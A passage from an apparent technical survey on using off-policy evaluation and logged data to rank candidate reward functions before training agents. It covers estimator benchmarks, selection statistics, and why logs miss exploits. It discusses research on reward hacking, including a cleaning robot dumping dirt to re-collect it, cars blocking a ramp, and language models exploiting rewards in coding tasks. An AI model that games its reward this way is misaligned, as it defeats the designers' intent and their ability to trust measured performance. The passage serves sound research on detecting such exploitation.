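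Long episodes remain difficult. On the hopper, when episodes lengthened from 128 to 1,000 steps, STITCH-OPE's log error rose from −4.34 to −1.61 and FQE's from −2.23 to −0.69. Part of this increase may be due to the larger returns of longer episodes. Goli and colleagues also warn that if the new policy often takes actions that the logging policy never takes, the model may generate impossible episodes and biased estimates. Their main tests used policies that differed in skill, and they didn't test policies that exploit a faulty reward.

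### Policies that exploit the model

The cleaning robot never empties its bin in the log, so a learned model has to extrapolate to predict what happens when it does. Suppose the model predicts that the floor stays clean, as it does when the robot waits. A policy that collects all the dirt and then dumps it would finish every simulated episode with a clean floor. The designer would give it a perfect score on the trusted measure, although the real robot would leave the room dirty.

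Such an error can inflate a policy's score even if the policy wasn't trained in the model. A designer who picks the highest-scoring of forty policies is more likely to pick one whose value the model overestimates. The risk is greater if offline RL also used the model for training, because training then searches for behaviour whose value the model overestimates. Scoring with a separate model, trained on a different part of the log, removes some of these shared errors, but both models still have to extrapolate to actions that neither part contains.

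The designer can check simulated episodes in ways that a single score doesn't allow. The dirt on the floor and in the bin should add up to the same amount at every step, so a simulation in which the robot empties its bin onto a floor that stays clean is obviously wrong. The designer can also measure how far the simulated states and actions are from the nearest logged ones, and compare several models' predictions. If a policy's high score depends on steps that are far from the log, or on which the models' predictions differ, the designer should test the policy in the real environment before trusting its rank.

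## How well the estimates rank candidates

The designer now has a score for each candidate's offline-trained policy and needs to know how far to trust the resulting ranking. Researchers have tested off-policy evaluation (OPE) on simulated tasks, where they can run every policy to find its true value. The estimates often rank policies well when the policies stay close to the logged behaviour, but much less well when they don't.

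### No consistent winner among estimators

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 OPE methods in eight environments, from small graphs to the Atari driving game Enduro. They ran each policy 10,000 times to find its true value and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. No method was consistently the best, but MAGIC came closest, with an error within 10% of the lowest in 30% of the conditions. MAGIC mixes estimates that each use importance weights up to some step of the episode and values learned by fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) after it. FQE alone came within 10% of the lowest error in 23.7% of the conditions, and the best form of importance sampling (IS) did so in 4.7%.

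In Enduro, where episodes last 1,000 steps, the methods based on learned values or models didn't clearly outperform the average return in the log. That average can't rank policies because it is the same for all of them.

Voloshin and colleagues compared the effect of long episodes with that of *policy mismatch*, the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for an action. Raising this ratio to the power of the number of steps gives the largest possible importance weight, so a ratio of 2 over 16 steps and a ratio of 16 over 4 steps both give 65,536. Starting from short episodes and similar policies, they increased this weight by the same amount twice, once by lengthening the episodes and once by increasing the mismatch. The estimates became about 10 times less accurate with longer episodes and about 100 times less accurate with greater mismatch.

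The difference matters even more for ranking than it appears from these numbers. All the candidates' policies usually face episodes of similar length, so a long horizon makes every score less reliable, but mismatch varies between candidates and makes some scores much less reliable than others in the same list.

### Rankings in the deep OPE benchmark

The benchmark by Fu and colleagues directly measures how well estimators rank policies. One part uses RL Unplugged, a collection of logs from online training runs, and the policies come from offline RL on the same logs that the estimators use. The other part uses D4RL, whose logs come from sources such as random behaviour, human demonstrations and partly trained agents, and most of the policies are snapshots from online training. The rank correlation was 0.69 on RL Unplugged and 0.25 on D4RL, both close to what the best methods achieved.

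The table gives each method's median across tasks. A regret of 1 means no selected policy is better than the worst policy. DICE and VPM are forms of marginalised IS.

| Method | Rank correlation, RL Unplugged | Regret@5, RL Unplugged | Rank correlation, D4RL | Regret@1, D4RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model, one variable at a time | 0.90 | 0.04 | – | – |
| Learned model, all variables at once | 0.64 | 0.24 | – | – |
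| FQE, squared error | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| FQE, distribution of returns | 0.69 | 0.11 | – | – |
| Doubly robust | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| VPM | 0.01 | 0.41 | −0.05 | 0.28 |
| DICE | −0.11 | 0.44 | −0.19 | 0.38 |
| IS | −0.17 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Importance sampling had the worst correlation on RL Unplugged but the lowest regret on D4RL. It might do better for a designer who saved the logging policy's action probabilities, because Fu and colleagues had to estimate them from the data.

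Some methods failed severely on individual tasks, which the medians don't show. The best learned model had a rank correlation of 0.98 on a walking task but −0.33 on a task where a robot arm inserts a ball. On a humanoid running task, IS reached 0.91 and FQE with squared error got −0.02. Even the best of the five policies that FQE scored highest there was almost as bad as the worst policy in the whole set, with a regret of 0.99. The two leading methods, the learned model and the distributional version of FQE, failed in different ways. The learned model gave all policies similar values, so a designer can at least see from the scores that the ranking means little. Distributional FQE greatly overestimated poor policies, which a designer can't detect from the scores alone.

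The accuracy of the ranking depends on the log as much as on the method. On the half-cheetah task, FQE's rank correlation was 0.78 when the log came from an expert and −0.11 when it came from random behaviour. Each of these figures is a rough estimate, because most D4RL tasks have only 11 policies to rank. With 11 items, the correlation between two unrelated rankings varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.32.

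Other tests confirm that a method can rank policies backwards. In *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021), every standard estimator had a negative rank correlation on at least one of 12 tasks. The paper's method, which learns to rank from policies whose performance is already known, had no negative correlations. A designer who has already retrained a few agents has some such data, but probably too little to train this kind of method.

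Learned models have improved since 2021. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) describes energy-based transition models, a newer type, as the state of the art on the deep OPE benchmark. STITCH-OPE, described in the previous section, averaged 0.81 on its five tasks.

### Policies close to the log are easier to rank

Paine and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on the algorithm that produced the policies. Of the 256 policies for each task, 64 came from plain imitation of the logged actions and 128 from critic-regularised regression (CRR), which also imitates logged actions but favours those with high estimated value. The other 64 came from D4PG, which trains policies to choose the actions with the highest estimated value, without any constraint to keep them close to the logged actions.

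On most tasks, FQE's rank correlation was above 0.9 among the imitation policies and among the CRR policies. Among the D4PG policies, it was low on the hardest tasks, which involve steering a simulated humanoid from camera images. Rankings of all 256 policies together were also poor on those tasks because FQE scored the D4PG policies too high.

Each algorithm also produces value estimates during training, and these were worse. They overestimated nearly every policy, and on the humanoid tasks they made D4PG look like the best algorithm when it was the worst. Running FQE on the finished policies reduced the overestimation considerably but didn't remove it. A designer should therefore never rank candidates by the value estimates from offline training, even when the training reward is the trusted measure.

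Tang and Wiens got similarly good rankings under favourable conditions. They simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and trained 96 policies with different network sizes, learning rates and training lengths. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps, and a policy earned +1 if the patient survived and −1 if not. The logging policy chose treatments at random, so the log covered the actions well. The training and evaluation logs each had 10,000 episodes.

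| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted IS | 0.74 |
| Learned model | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |

All four methods had almost no regret when the researchers took the best of the five top-scored policies. When they took only the top policy, the doubly robust method sometimes lost more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Regret rose slightly when the evaluation log came from a nearly optimal policy that explored less, which is relevant because real doctors don't choose treatments at random.

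These results support training the candidates' policies with a pessimistic algorithm, which keeps them close to the log, where OPE works best. They also suggest that the ranking could be unfair if one candidate's policy strays further from the log than the others, because FQE is likely to overestimate that policy, and this alone may raise the candidate's rank.

### Choosing an estimator without the true values

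Since no method is reliably the best, the designer has to choose one, along with its settings. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that OPE can be used to select the settings for offline RL, but OPE has settings of its own that also have to be selected. They also found that FQE often diverges on policies trained with CQL, the pessimistic method described earlier, so the choice can matter a great deal.

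An obvious test is to check each value function Q against held-out steps and choose the one with the smallest average squared error,

(Q(s,a) − r − γQ(s′,π(s′)))²

This test can reject the correct reward function when outcomes are random. Suppose a cleaning robot enters a room that is equally likely to contain no dirt or two units of dirt, and collects whatever is there. Entering earns no reward, γ = 1, and the log contains both outcomes equally often.

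| Value function | Before entering | In the empty room | In the dirty room | Average squared error | Tournament score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Wrong | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The correct function has a squared error of 1 every time the robot enters, because the room is always one unit better or worse than average. The wrong function makes the two rooms look more alike, so it has smaller errors and ranks higher.

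The last column uses the *LSTD-Tournament* of Liu and colleagues. For each value function, it multiplies the unsquared error at each step by the value that some function in the competition gives that step, then averages the results. It repeats this with every function in the competition and keeps the largest average, ignoring the sign. Random surprises cancel out in these averages, so the correct function scores zero. In Liu and colleagues' tests on a simulated hopper with 15 possible versions of the physics, the method was more reliable than the alternatives. Like most of the methods they tried, it became less accurate as they replaced data from the evaluated policy with data from a very different one.

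van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, multiply the errors by the differences between value functions instead, and subtract a penalty that allows for none of the functions being correct. On the hopper, their method's average error was 1.78 in units of return, compared with 2.46 for the better version of LSTD-Tournament and 6.75 for the squared-error test. With poor coverage, its error was about three times as large, at 5.26.

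Their results on policies from the deep OPE benchmark are less encouraging. They trained 60 versions of FQE for each of 220 combinations of robot, log and policy, then used each selection method to choose one. With every tournament method, the chosen estimate was wrong by an average of about 0.6 times the range between the best and worst policies' true values. Somebody who knew that range and always guessed its midpoint would never be wrong by more than half of it. A ranking could still be useful, because errors shared by all policies don't change their order. But selecting a different version of FQE for each policy makes shared errors less likely, so it is safer to use the same settings for every candidate.

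### What the benchmarks leave out

None of these studies ranks reward functions. Their policies differ mostly in algorithm, settings or amount of training, and the researchers compared each estimate with the true value of the same policy. The results therefore don't measure the gap between an offline-trained policy and a retrained agent.

A direct test would take a set of candidate rewards and one log, score each candidate by the procedure described here, train an agent online on each candidate, and compare the two rankings. Until somebody reports one, the benchmark figures are best read as optimistic. Suppose OPE ranks the offline-trained policies with a correlation of 0.69, and those policies' true values have a correlation of 0.7 with the retrained agents' values. If the two sources of error are unrelated, the correlation between score and outcome is about 0.69 × 0.7 = 0.48. The 0.7 is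 made up for illustration, and these benchmarks don't indicate the real number.

Benchmark policies also differ from one another more than serious candidates do. The D4RL sets often run from random behaviour to expert skill, whereas screening has already removed the worst candidate rewards. If the true values have a standard deviation of s and the scores' errors have a standard deviation of n, the correlation between scores and true values is

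s / √(s² + n²)

With n = 1, this is 0.89 for s = 2 and 0.45 for s = 0.5. An estimator with the same errors can therefore score well on a benchmark of widely differing candidates and much worse on a list of similar ones.

### Why the top score is too high

Suppose 20 candidates are equally good, and each score equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each candidate's score is right on average, but the highest of the 20 scores exceeds the true value by an average of 1.87. The probability that all 20 errors are below x is Φ(x)²⁰, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. This reaches one half at x = 1.82, which is therefore the median of the highest error.

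| Number of equally good candidates | Average excess of the top score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 40 | 2.16 |

If all 20 robots would leave 80% of the floor clean and each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the highest-scoring robot will appear to leave about 89% clean. A designer could easily mistake this for an improvement over the current robot.

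The excess is smaller when some candidates really are better. If the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 5 points, half of any lead over the average is expected to be error, so a candidate that scores 90 when the average is 80 should be expected to achieve about 85. More generally, the designer can estimate the true lead by multiplying the measured lead by s²/(s² + n²), where s is the standard deviation of the true values and n is that of the errors.

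Unequal errors cause a worse problem, because the noisiest score has the best chance of coming first. If 19 of the 20 equally good candidates have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and the last has a standard deviation of 4, the last one wins about a third of the time instead of one time in 20. The noisiest score is likely to belong to the candidate whose policy is furthest from the log, so choosing the top score tends to favour candidates with the least relevant data in the log.

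### Making a shortlist

Keeping separate data for training and evaluation helps, but it doesn't remove the excess in the table, because the designer still picks the highest of many noisy scores on the evaluation data. Estimating the winner's value without this excess requires a third part of the log that isn't used for training or choosing. Splitting the evaluation data to get this part adds noise, since halving the data multiplies the standard error by about 1.4. When the log is small, it may be better to use all the evaluation data for ranking and measure the winner's value with real runs. Paine and colleagues trained and evaluated on the same data and still got good rankings of policies close to the log.

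The designer should also put intervals on the differences between candidates instead of on each score. All the scores come from the same log, so an unusually easy set of episodes raises most of them together. Suppose two scores each have a standard error of 5 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then √(25 + 25 − 40) = 3.2 points, compared with 7.1 if the errors were independent. To estimate this standard error from the evaluation log, the designer can randomly draw whole episodes with replacement to make a new log of the same size, then score both policies on it and record the difference. After many draws, the standard deviation of the recorded differences estimates the standard error. FQE has to be fitted again for each draw, so this can take a lot of computation.

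From a shortlist of K candidates, the designer can keep every candidate whose score is within z standard errors of the top score, using the standard error of the difference between the two scores. Here z is the value that a normal error exceeds with probability 0.05/(K − 1). For 20 candidates, z is 2.79, so if every difference has a standard error of 3.2 points, the cutoff is about 9 points below the top. The rule drops the best policy only if error alone puts one of the other 19 ahead of it by more than that margin. Each has at most a 0.05/19 chance of doing so, which makes the total chance at most 5%. When the standard errors differ, the designer applies the rule to each pair, which gives a candidate with a noisy score a wider margin.

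The 5% covers only random error in the scores of offline-trained policies. It doesn't include a network's errors on unlogged actions or the difference between an offline-trained policy and a retrained agent.

Comparing estimators that rely on different assumptions, such as FQE and weighted IS, can reveal some of the errors that resampling misses. Tang and Wiens found that averaging the scores or ranks from these two methods gave less regret than the doubly robust method and about as little as FQE alone. Averaging can still rank a good candidate too low if one method scores it far too low. The designer can instead combine the top few candidates from each method, because the combined list never has higher regret than the better of the two lists. On the humanoid running task in the deep OPE benchmark, the top five policies from FQE had a regret of 0.99 and the top five from IS had 0.31, so a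 combined list of up to ten policies would have had at most 0.31.

In the two-stage selection mentioned earlier, Tang and Wiens used weighted IS to narrow 96 policies to 24, then ranked those with FQE. This required a quarter of the FQE runs, and its regret was equal to or slightly lower than that of FQE on all 96. It worked less well when the evaluation log had only 500 episodes, because weighted IS was then too noisy to make the first cut safely.

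Some candidates will have almost meaningless scores, for example because the effective sample size is close to 1 or FQE diverged. The designer should list these separately as unscored, since a low score from a failed estimate isn't evidence against the reward. A candidate that scores no better than the wrong-reward controls is also unproven rather than bad.

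## Why a log misses exploits that an online learner finds

### Identical labels, identical scores

Suppose the cleaning robot never emptied its bin onto the floor during logging. Candidates A and C differ only when the robot dumps dirt, so relabeling the log with either one produces the same data. Offline RL and every later step then receive the same input for both candidates, so both must get the same score (or the same distribution of scores, if training involves random choices). Yet an agent trained online on C would clean the floor, while one trained on A could learn to dump the dirt and collect it again. Neither a better algorithm nor more data from the same robot can distinguish the two candidates.

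*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this argument. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R produces, in this case the log relabeled with R, and let h be any calculation on those data. If f(A) = f(C), then h(f(A)) = h(f(C)), so no calculation on the data can distinguish A from C.

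Their term for changing a reward only on a chosen set of transitions is *masking*. Masking is harmless if no policy can reach those transitions, because the change can't affect what an agent does. The dumping transitions are missing from the log, but an agent can easily reach them.

The argument applies only to methods that use nothing about a candidate except its labels on logged steps. A designer who has the reward code can also run it on an invented step. If the robot empties a bin containing three units, A gives 0 and C gives −3, so the candidates differ. To tell whether the difference matters, the designer also has to know whether the robot can collect the dumped dirt again. If the reward is a person's grade, there is no code to run.

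A model of the environment can supply the missing steps. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, train such a model on recorded data, then search it for imagined trajectories to show to a person. Some of these trajectories maximise the learned reward, so that the person can spot bad behaviour that the reward favours. The search maximises

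J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

where J measures how useful trajectory τ would be to label and p is its probability under the model. With λ at zero, the trajectories can be incomprehensible. With a large λ, they stay too close to ordinary behaviour to reveal much. In a navigation task with simulated users, the resulting agent never entered an unsafe state, while agents trained with the alternative methods failed 75% of the time.

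However, Reddy and colleagues trained their model on random behaviour that explored widely. A model trained on the cleaning robot's log might wrongly predict that emptying the bin leaves the floor clean. Even a perfect search for high reward under A would then miss the dumping trick.

### The arithmetic of finding an exploit

Suppose an exploit requires six particular actions in a row, the robot has one chance per episode to perform them, and the logging policy takes each with probability 0.1. The exploit then occurs in one episode in a million on average. A log of 10,000 episodes has a 1% chance of containing it, and the designer would need about three million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

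An online learner changes the data it collects as it learns. If each of the six actions earns a little extra reward, the learner needs about ten attempts to find the first. It can then repeat that action every time and look for the second, so it finds the whole sequence in about 60 attempts. If the reward comes only after the sixth action, a learner that explores at random also needs about a million episodes to find the exploit, but it can then repeat it.

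Candidate A is closer to the easy case. Once the floor is clean, the robot earns nothing by waiting. If it dumps dirt once while exploring, it can collect that dirt, which it can already do, and its return goes up.

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this disadvantage is unavoidable in the worst case. They consider a logging policy chosen before anyone knows how the environment behaves. Even with the best such policy, finding a policy within ε of the best can take a number of episodes proportional to

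A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

where A is the number of actions, S the number of states and H the episode length. With ten actions, six steps and at least seven states, the first factor is a million, as in the example. Methods that adjust their data collection as they go need a number of episodes that grows only polynomially. The theorem applies to exploits because an exploit can be the best policy under a faulty candidate.

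Starting with a good logging policy doesn't remove the exponential growth. Xiao and colleagues also observe that promising results in offline RL almost always come from logs of a near-optimal policy with added noise. The behaviour in such a log is close to the best for the intended task, but it may be very far from the best under a flawed reward function.

Some faults in a reward show up soon after an agent starts training on it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes "reward flooding", in which an agent accumulates bonuses without finishing the task. The paper checks training runs of 500 episodes and flags a reward when the agent's average return is above 0.5 but it succeeds less than 20% of the time. This rule can give false alarms, and it depends on the agent having learned to collect the bonuses. A log from an agent with a different goal may never show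 that behavior.

### What zero occurrences prove

If the designer finds no instance of an exploit in 10,000 logged episodes, they can say with 95% confidence that the logging policy performs it in fewer than about 3 episodes in 10,000. If the policy performed the exploit with probability p per episode, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% at p = 0.0003. This calculation assumes that the episodes are independent and that the designer would recognise the exploit. For a log from several policies, the bound applies to their average rate.

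An exploit that is rare in the log can become common once an agent is trained. Suppose the exploit takes six actions, and training raises the probability of each from 0.1 to 0.9. The probability of the whole sequence rises from one in a million to 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Making each action nine times as likely makes the exploit about 531,000 times as likely.

The bound carries over to a new policy only if that policy stays very close to the logging policy. If no action becomes more than 1.1 times as likely at any of ten steps, no episode can become more than 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as likely, and the limit rises from 3 to about 8 in 10,000. If actions can become twice as likely at each step, the factor is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and the limit is about 31%.

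### The pessimism dilemma

Pessimistic offline training avoids any exploit that the log doesn't contain. Training without pessimism can produce imaginary exploits, because the network may overrate unlogged actions.

Two hypothetical cleaning robots have the same controls, but the command to empty the bin drops the dirt onto the floor on the first robot and does nothing on the second, because its dirt is in a sealed bag. Neither robot used the command during logging, so their logs can be identical. The table shows what happens when the designer trains a policy offline on candidate A, if the unrestricted method overrates the command.

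| Training method | First robot: A has an exploit | Second robot: A has no exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, so the policy never uses the command | Misses the exploit | Correct |
| Unrestricted, so the policy uses the command | Correct by luck | False alarm |

Since the logs are the same, the designer can't determine which column applies by running any test on them. An intermediate level of pessimism only changes how high the network's estimate has to be before the policy acts on it. Training several networks may show that their estimates for the command differ, but not which estimate is right.

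The proof behind the "survival instinct" shows the same limitation. Li and colleagues show that a sufficiently pessimistic method does nearly as well as possible under the logged reward and under a set of other rewards that agree with it on the log but differ elsewhere. This protects anyone who uses the offline-trained policy, but it also means that the policy carries no information about the steps on which A and C differ.

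Pessimism can also hide good behaviour. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that too much pessimism makes training underestimate and exclude good policies. A candidate reward function that would teach the robot a better cleaning method than any in the log could therefore score no higher than one that teaches it nothing new.

A designer can still use the output of unrestricted training to identify possible exploits to test. If the network gives a high value to emptying the bin, one trial on the real robot would show whether the dirt lands on the floor. This works only for exploits that the network happens to overrate.

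A policy that behaves well after pessimistic training may also exploit its reward once it starts learning online. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained reasoning models offline at three levels of conservatism and then continued their training online. The measured damage from this reward hacking rose from 31.1 at the lowest level to 43.0 at the middle level and 145.8 at the highest. Three levels in one setting are not enough to establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to treat cautious offline behaviour as evidence that a reward is safe.

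### Small errors and large losses

The log may contain a few examples of an exploit, so the candidates' labels differ slightly. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) analyses this situation, in which low error on the data doesn't rule out high *regret*, the loss compared with the best policy under the true reward.

The cleaning robot shows how this happens. Treat C as the true reward, and suppose the log contains one dump of three units in every 10,000 steps. A and C differ by 3 on that step and agree on all others, so the average squared error is 9/10,000 = 0.0009. The dumping policy empties the bin on two steps in ten, which is 2,000 times as often as in the log. For any policy π, the average error over its own steps is at most

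√(C^π · ε)

where ε is the average squared error on the log and C^π is the coverage ratio defined earlier. Only the dumping steps have any error, so the bound here is √(2,000 × 0.0009) = 1.34 per step. The actual error is 0.6 per step, or 6 over the episode, which is the difference between the policy's return of 8 under A and 2 under C. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 per step for this policy, the designer would need an average squared error of 0.000005 on the log.

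In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this kind of coverage argument to turn reward errors into regret bounds for one-step decisions. They first subtract each situation's average error, since adding the same amount to every action's reward in a situation doesn't change which action is best. A reward with a large error on the log can therefore be harmless, while one with a tiny error can do a lot of harm.

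Stronger optimisation makes the harmful errors in a learned reward matter more. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as a weighted sum of what people accept and a spurious part. As optimisation gets stronger, the spurious part can come to determine what the system produces. In the paper's simplest example, with only two possible outputs, training lowers the rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive on the training data.

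Some faults of this kind don't depend on missing data, and a good log can reveal them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers people who judge a step partly by what it leads to. A reward learned from their comparisons then favours useful steps for their own sake. With one choice of numbers in the paper's example, the best policy averages 1 per step, while the policy that is best under the learned reward averages −1. The comparisons connect every state, so missing data doesn't cause the error. If a log covered these states equally well, offline RL on the learned reward should find the same bad policy, and OPE could show how bad it is.

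### Rewards that work only near the reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* on this difference between logged and optimised behaviour. They start with a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, and a *proxy* reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the base policy's steps. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy did.

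In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the true goal is to shorten everyone's journey. Average speed is a sensible proxy because, in normal traffic, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But cars trained to maximise average speed block the on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramp never join it. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so a log of their driving would show a good correlation between speed and shorter journeys, and no sign of the problem. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin treatment, in a small gardening game and in language model training.

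They also prove a bound on how far the true reward can fall. Let each gain be the change from the base policy's average reward, in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The χ² divergence measures how much the two policies differ in how often they visit each state-action pair. It is the variance, over the base policy's steps, of the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's.

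Suppose r is 0.8 and a policy gains 1.5 standard deviations on the proxy. If χ² is 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375. If χ² is 9, the true reward can be guaranteed only not to fall by more than 0.375. OPE also has more trouble when χ² is large, because reweighting n independent logged steps by these ratios leaves an effective sample size of n/(1 + χ²), which is a fifth of the log when χ² is 4 and a tenth when it is 9.

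The bound can mislead a designer who estimates r from a log. If the robot never empties its bin, A and C have a correlation of exactly 1, the penalty disappears, and any gain under A seems to be an equal gain under C. But the theorem covers only policies that do only things the base policy sometimes does, so it doesn't apply to the dumping policy.

Now suppose the base policy normally collects three units and waits, but dumps them on one step in a million. The correlation is then about 0.99998. The dumping policy gains 1.1 standard deviations under A, and the penalty is at least 1.3, so the bound correctly allows for a loss. But a log of 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of containing no dump. From such a log, the designer would estimate the correlation as 1 and conclude that there was no penalty.

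The proxy's correlation with the true reward breaks down only under optimisation, so the most informative behaviour to examine comes from a policy trained on the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) collects feedback on trajectories from such a policy and from a reference policy, corrects the reward, and repeats. It proves that, under certain assumptions, choosing these two policies works as well as searching for the most informative pair, up to a constant factor.

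### Sudden changes during training

Laidlaw and colleagues took the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks from a 2022 study by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, who had varied the agents' capability by changing network size, action precision, observation noise and training length. More capable agents often got more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In some cases, the agent's behaviour shifted abruptly at a certain level of capability, and true reward fell sharply.

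Such a threshold makes it risky to extrapolate from weaker agents. In their logs, the candidate reward and the trusted measure might rise together up to the point where a stronger agent would start to exploit the reward. The same risk arises if the designer uses a small network for offline training and a larger one for the final agent.

A change in behavior can look sudden even when training proceeds steadily. Suppose an exploit appears in one episode in 1,000 at first, and each update doubles its odds. Its share of episodes is still below 1% after three updates, but reaches about half after ten and 94% after fourteen. A log from the start of training could contain several examples of the exploit, but their frequency would be almost useless for predicting how common the exploit eventually becomes.

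Later work suggests that both slow and sudden changes are common. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports that exploits emerged gradually in 67% of cases, suddenly in 24% and intermittently in 9%, mostly between episodes 200 and 800. The split is uncertain, because the paper also gives 9% as the average for sudden onset in one comparison. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that in coding tasks, a language model that rarely exploits its reward at first can discover an exploit and quickly come to rely on it, and that the initial rate of exploitation doesn't determine when this happens.

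### Staying close to the logged behaviour

The designer can reduce this problem by keeping the final agent close to the logging policy during training. The log then covers most of what the agent will do, OPE works better, and the bound on unseen exploits is somewhat useful. Offline scores can then be a reasonable guide to the agent that the designer will use.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this by training agents online on the proxy with a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. The penalty column shows the best result among several types and strengths of penalty. In the gardening game, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered.

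| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every agent did worse than the base policy without a penalty and better than it with the best penalty. In the traffic and insulin tasks, agents trained with the best penalty improved about 85% as much as agents trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task they improved only 21% as much, either because good policies there differ greatly from the base policy or because the proxy gives too little guidance near it. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since choosing the best penalty requires knowing the true reward.

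The type of penalty matters too. Many methods, including the usual ones for language models, limit how much the agent's action probabilities change in each state. But over a long episode, small changes in action can lead to very different states. In the insulin task, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their bound instead depends on how much the states and actions the agent visits change. A designer who uses offline RL for the same purpose should therefore check which states a policy reaches, as well as how closely its actions match the log.

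Li and colleagues provide some evidence that pessimistic offline training can limit the states an agent visits. They removed every unsafe step from the logs of a safety benchmark and trained agents on the rest with two pessimistic methods. The agents did about as well as the best specialised method for each task, and mostly stayed safe, except on a group of tasks that involved moving in circles. The specialised methods used the full logs and were given each task's limit on unsafe behaviour.

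The designer has to train the final agent under the same limit that made the offline scores reliable, or the scores will describe a different agent. The limit holds the agent back most when the logged behaviour is poor, which is often why a designer wants a new reward function. A log from a robot that always leaves a third of the floor dirty can support reliable scores for small changes to its route, but it can't show which candidate reward function would teach the robot to clean the whole room.

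## Predicting the outcome of language model training

For language models, researchers have run a direct test that the deep off-policy evaluation (OPE) benchmark lacks. They score a set of reward functions using little compute, train a policy on each one, and compare the ranking by score with the ranking by trained policy performance. The scores come from simpler methods than OPE and often predict the trained policy's performance poorly.

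A prompt is the starting state, and the model's response is a sequence of actions, one for each *token* (a word or part of a word). The log is a set of prompts with sampled responses. The candidates are usually reward models, here language models fine-tuned to judge responses, and relabeling means running each one on the stored responses. The policy calculates a probability for every token it writes, and multiplying these gives the exact probability of a response under the old policy or a new one, as long as the designer uses the same sampling settings as the log. Some settings exclude the least likely tokens, which rules out importance sampling (IS) for any policy that can choose those tokens.

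Importance sampling is unreliable even with exact probabilities, because responses are long. If the mean squared ratio is only 1.01 per token and tokens are independent, 500-token responses leave an effective sample size (ESS) of less than 1% of the log. The designer can make the log very large by sampling new responses from the starting model at any time, usually for much less than the cost of training. But the log will still contain only what the model would write before training.

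### Scoring reward models on fixed responses

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring its *ranking accuracy*. They collect several responses to each prompt, mark the best one, and calculate the share of prompts for which the reward model scores that response highest. This test doesn't involve a policy. Like the alignment coefficient used for screening, it checks only how a candidate orders existing behaviour.

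*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test of this kind with 1,865 prompts. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25% on them. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. One part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well there, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another. The best reward model scored 84.1% overall, and leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

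*Best-of-n* selection is closer to training. The designer draws n responses to each prompt from the starting model, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and applies the trusted measure to the responses kept. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this leaves the model unchanged. The designer can also reuse the same responses for every candidate reward model. With 1,000 prompts and n = 16, forty reward models can score the same 16,000 responses.

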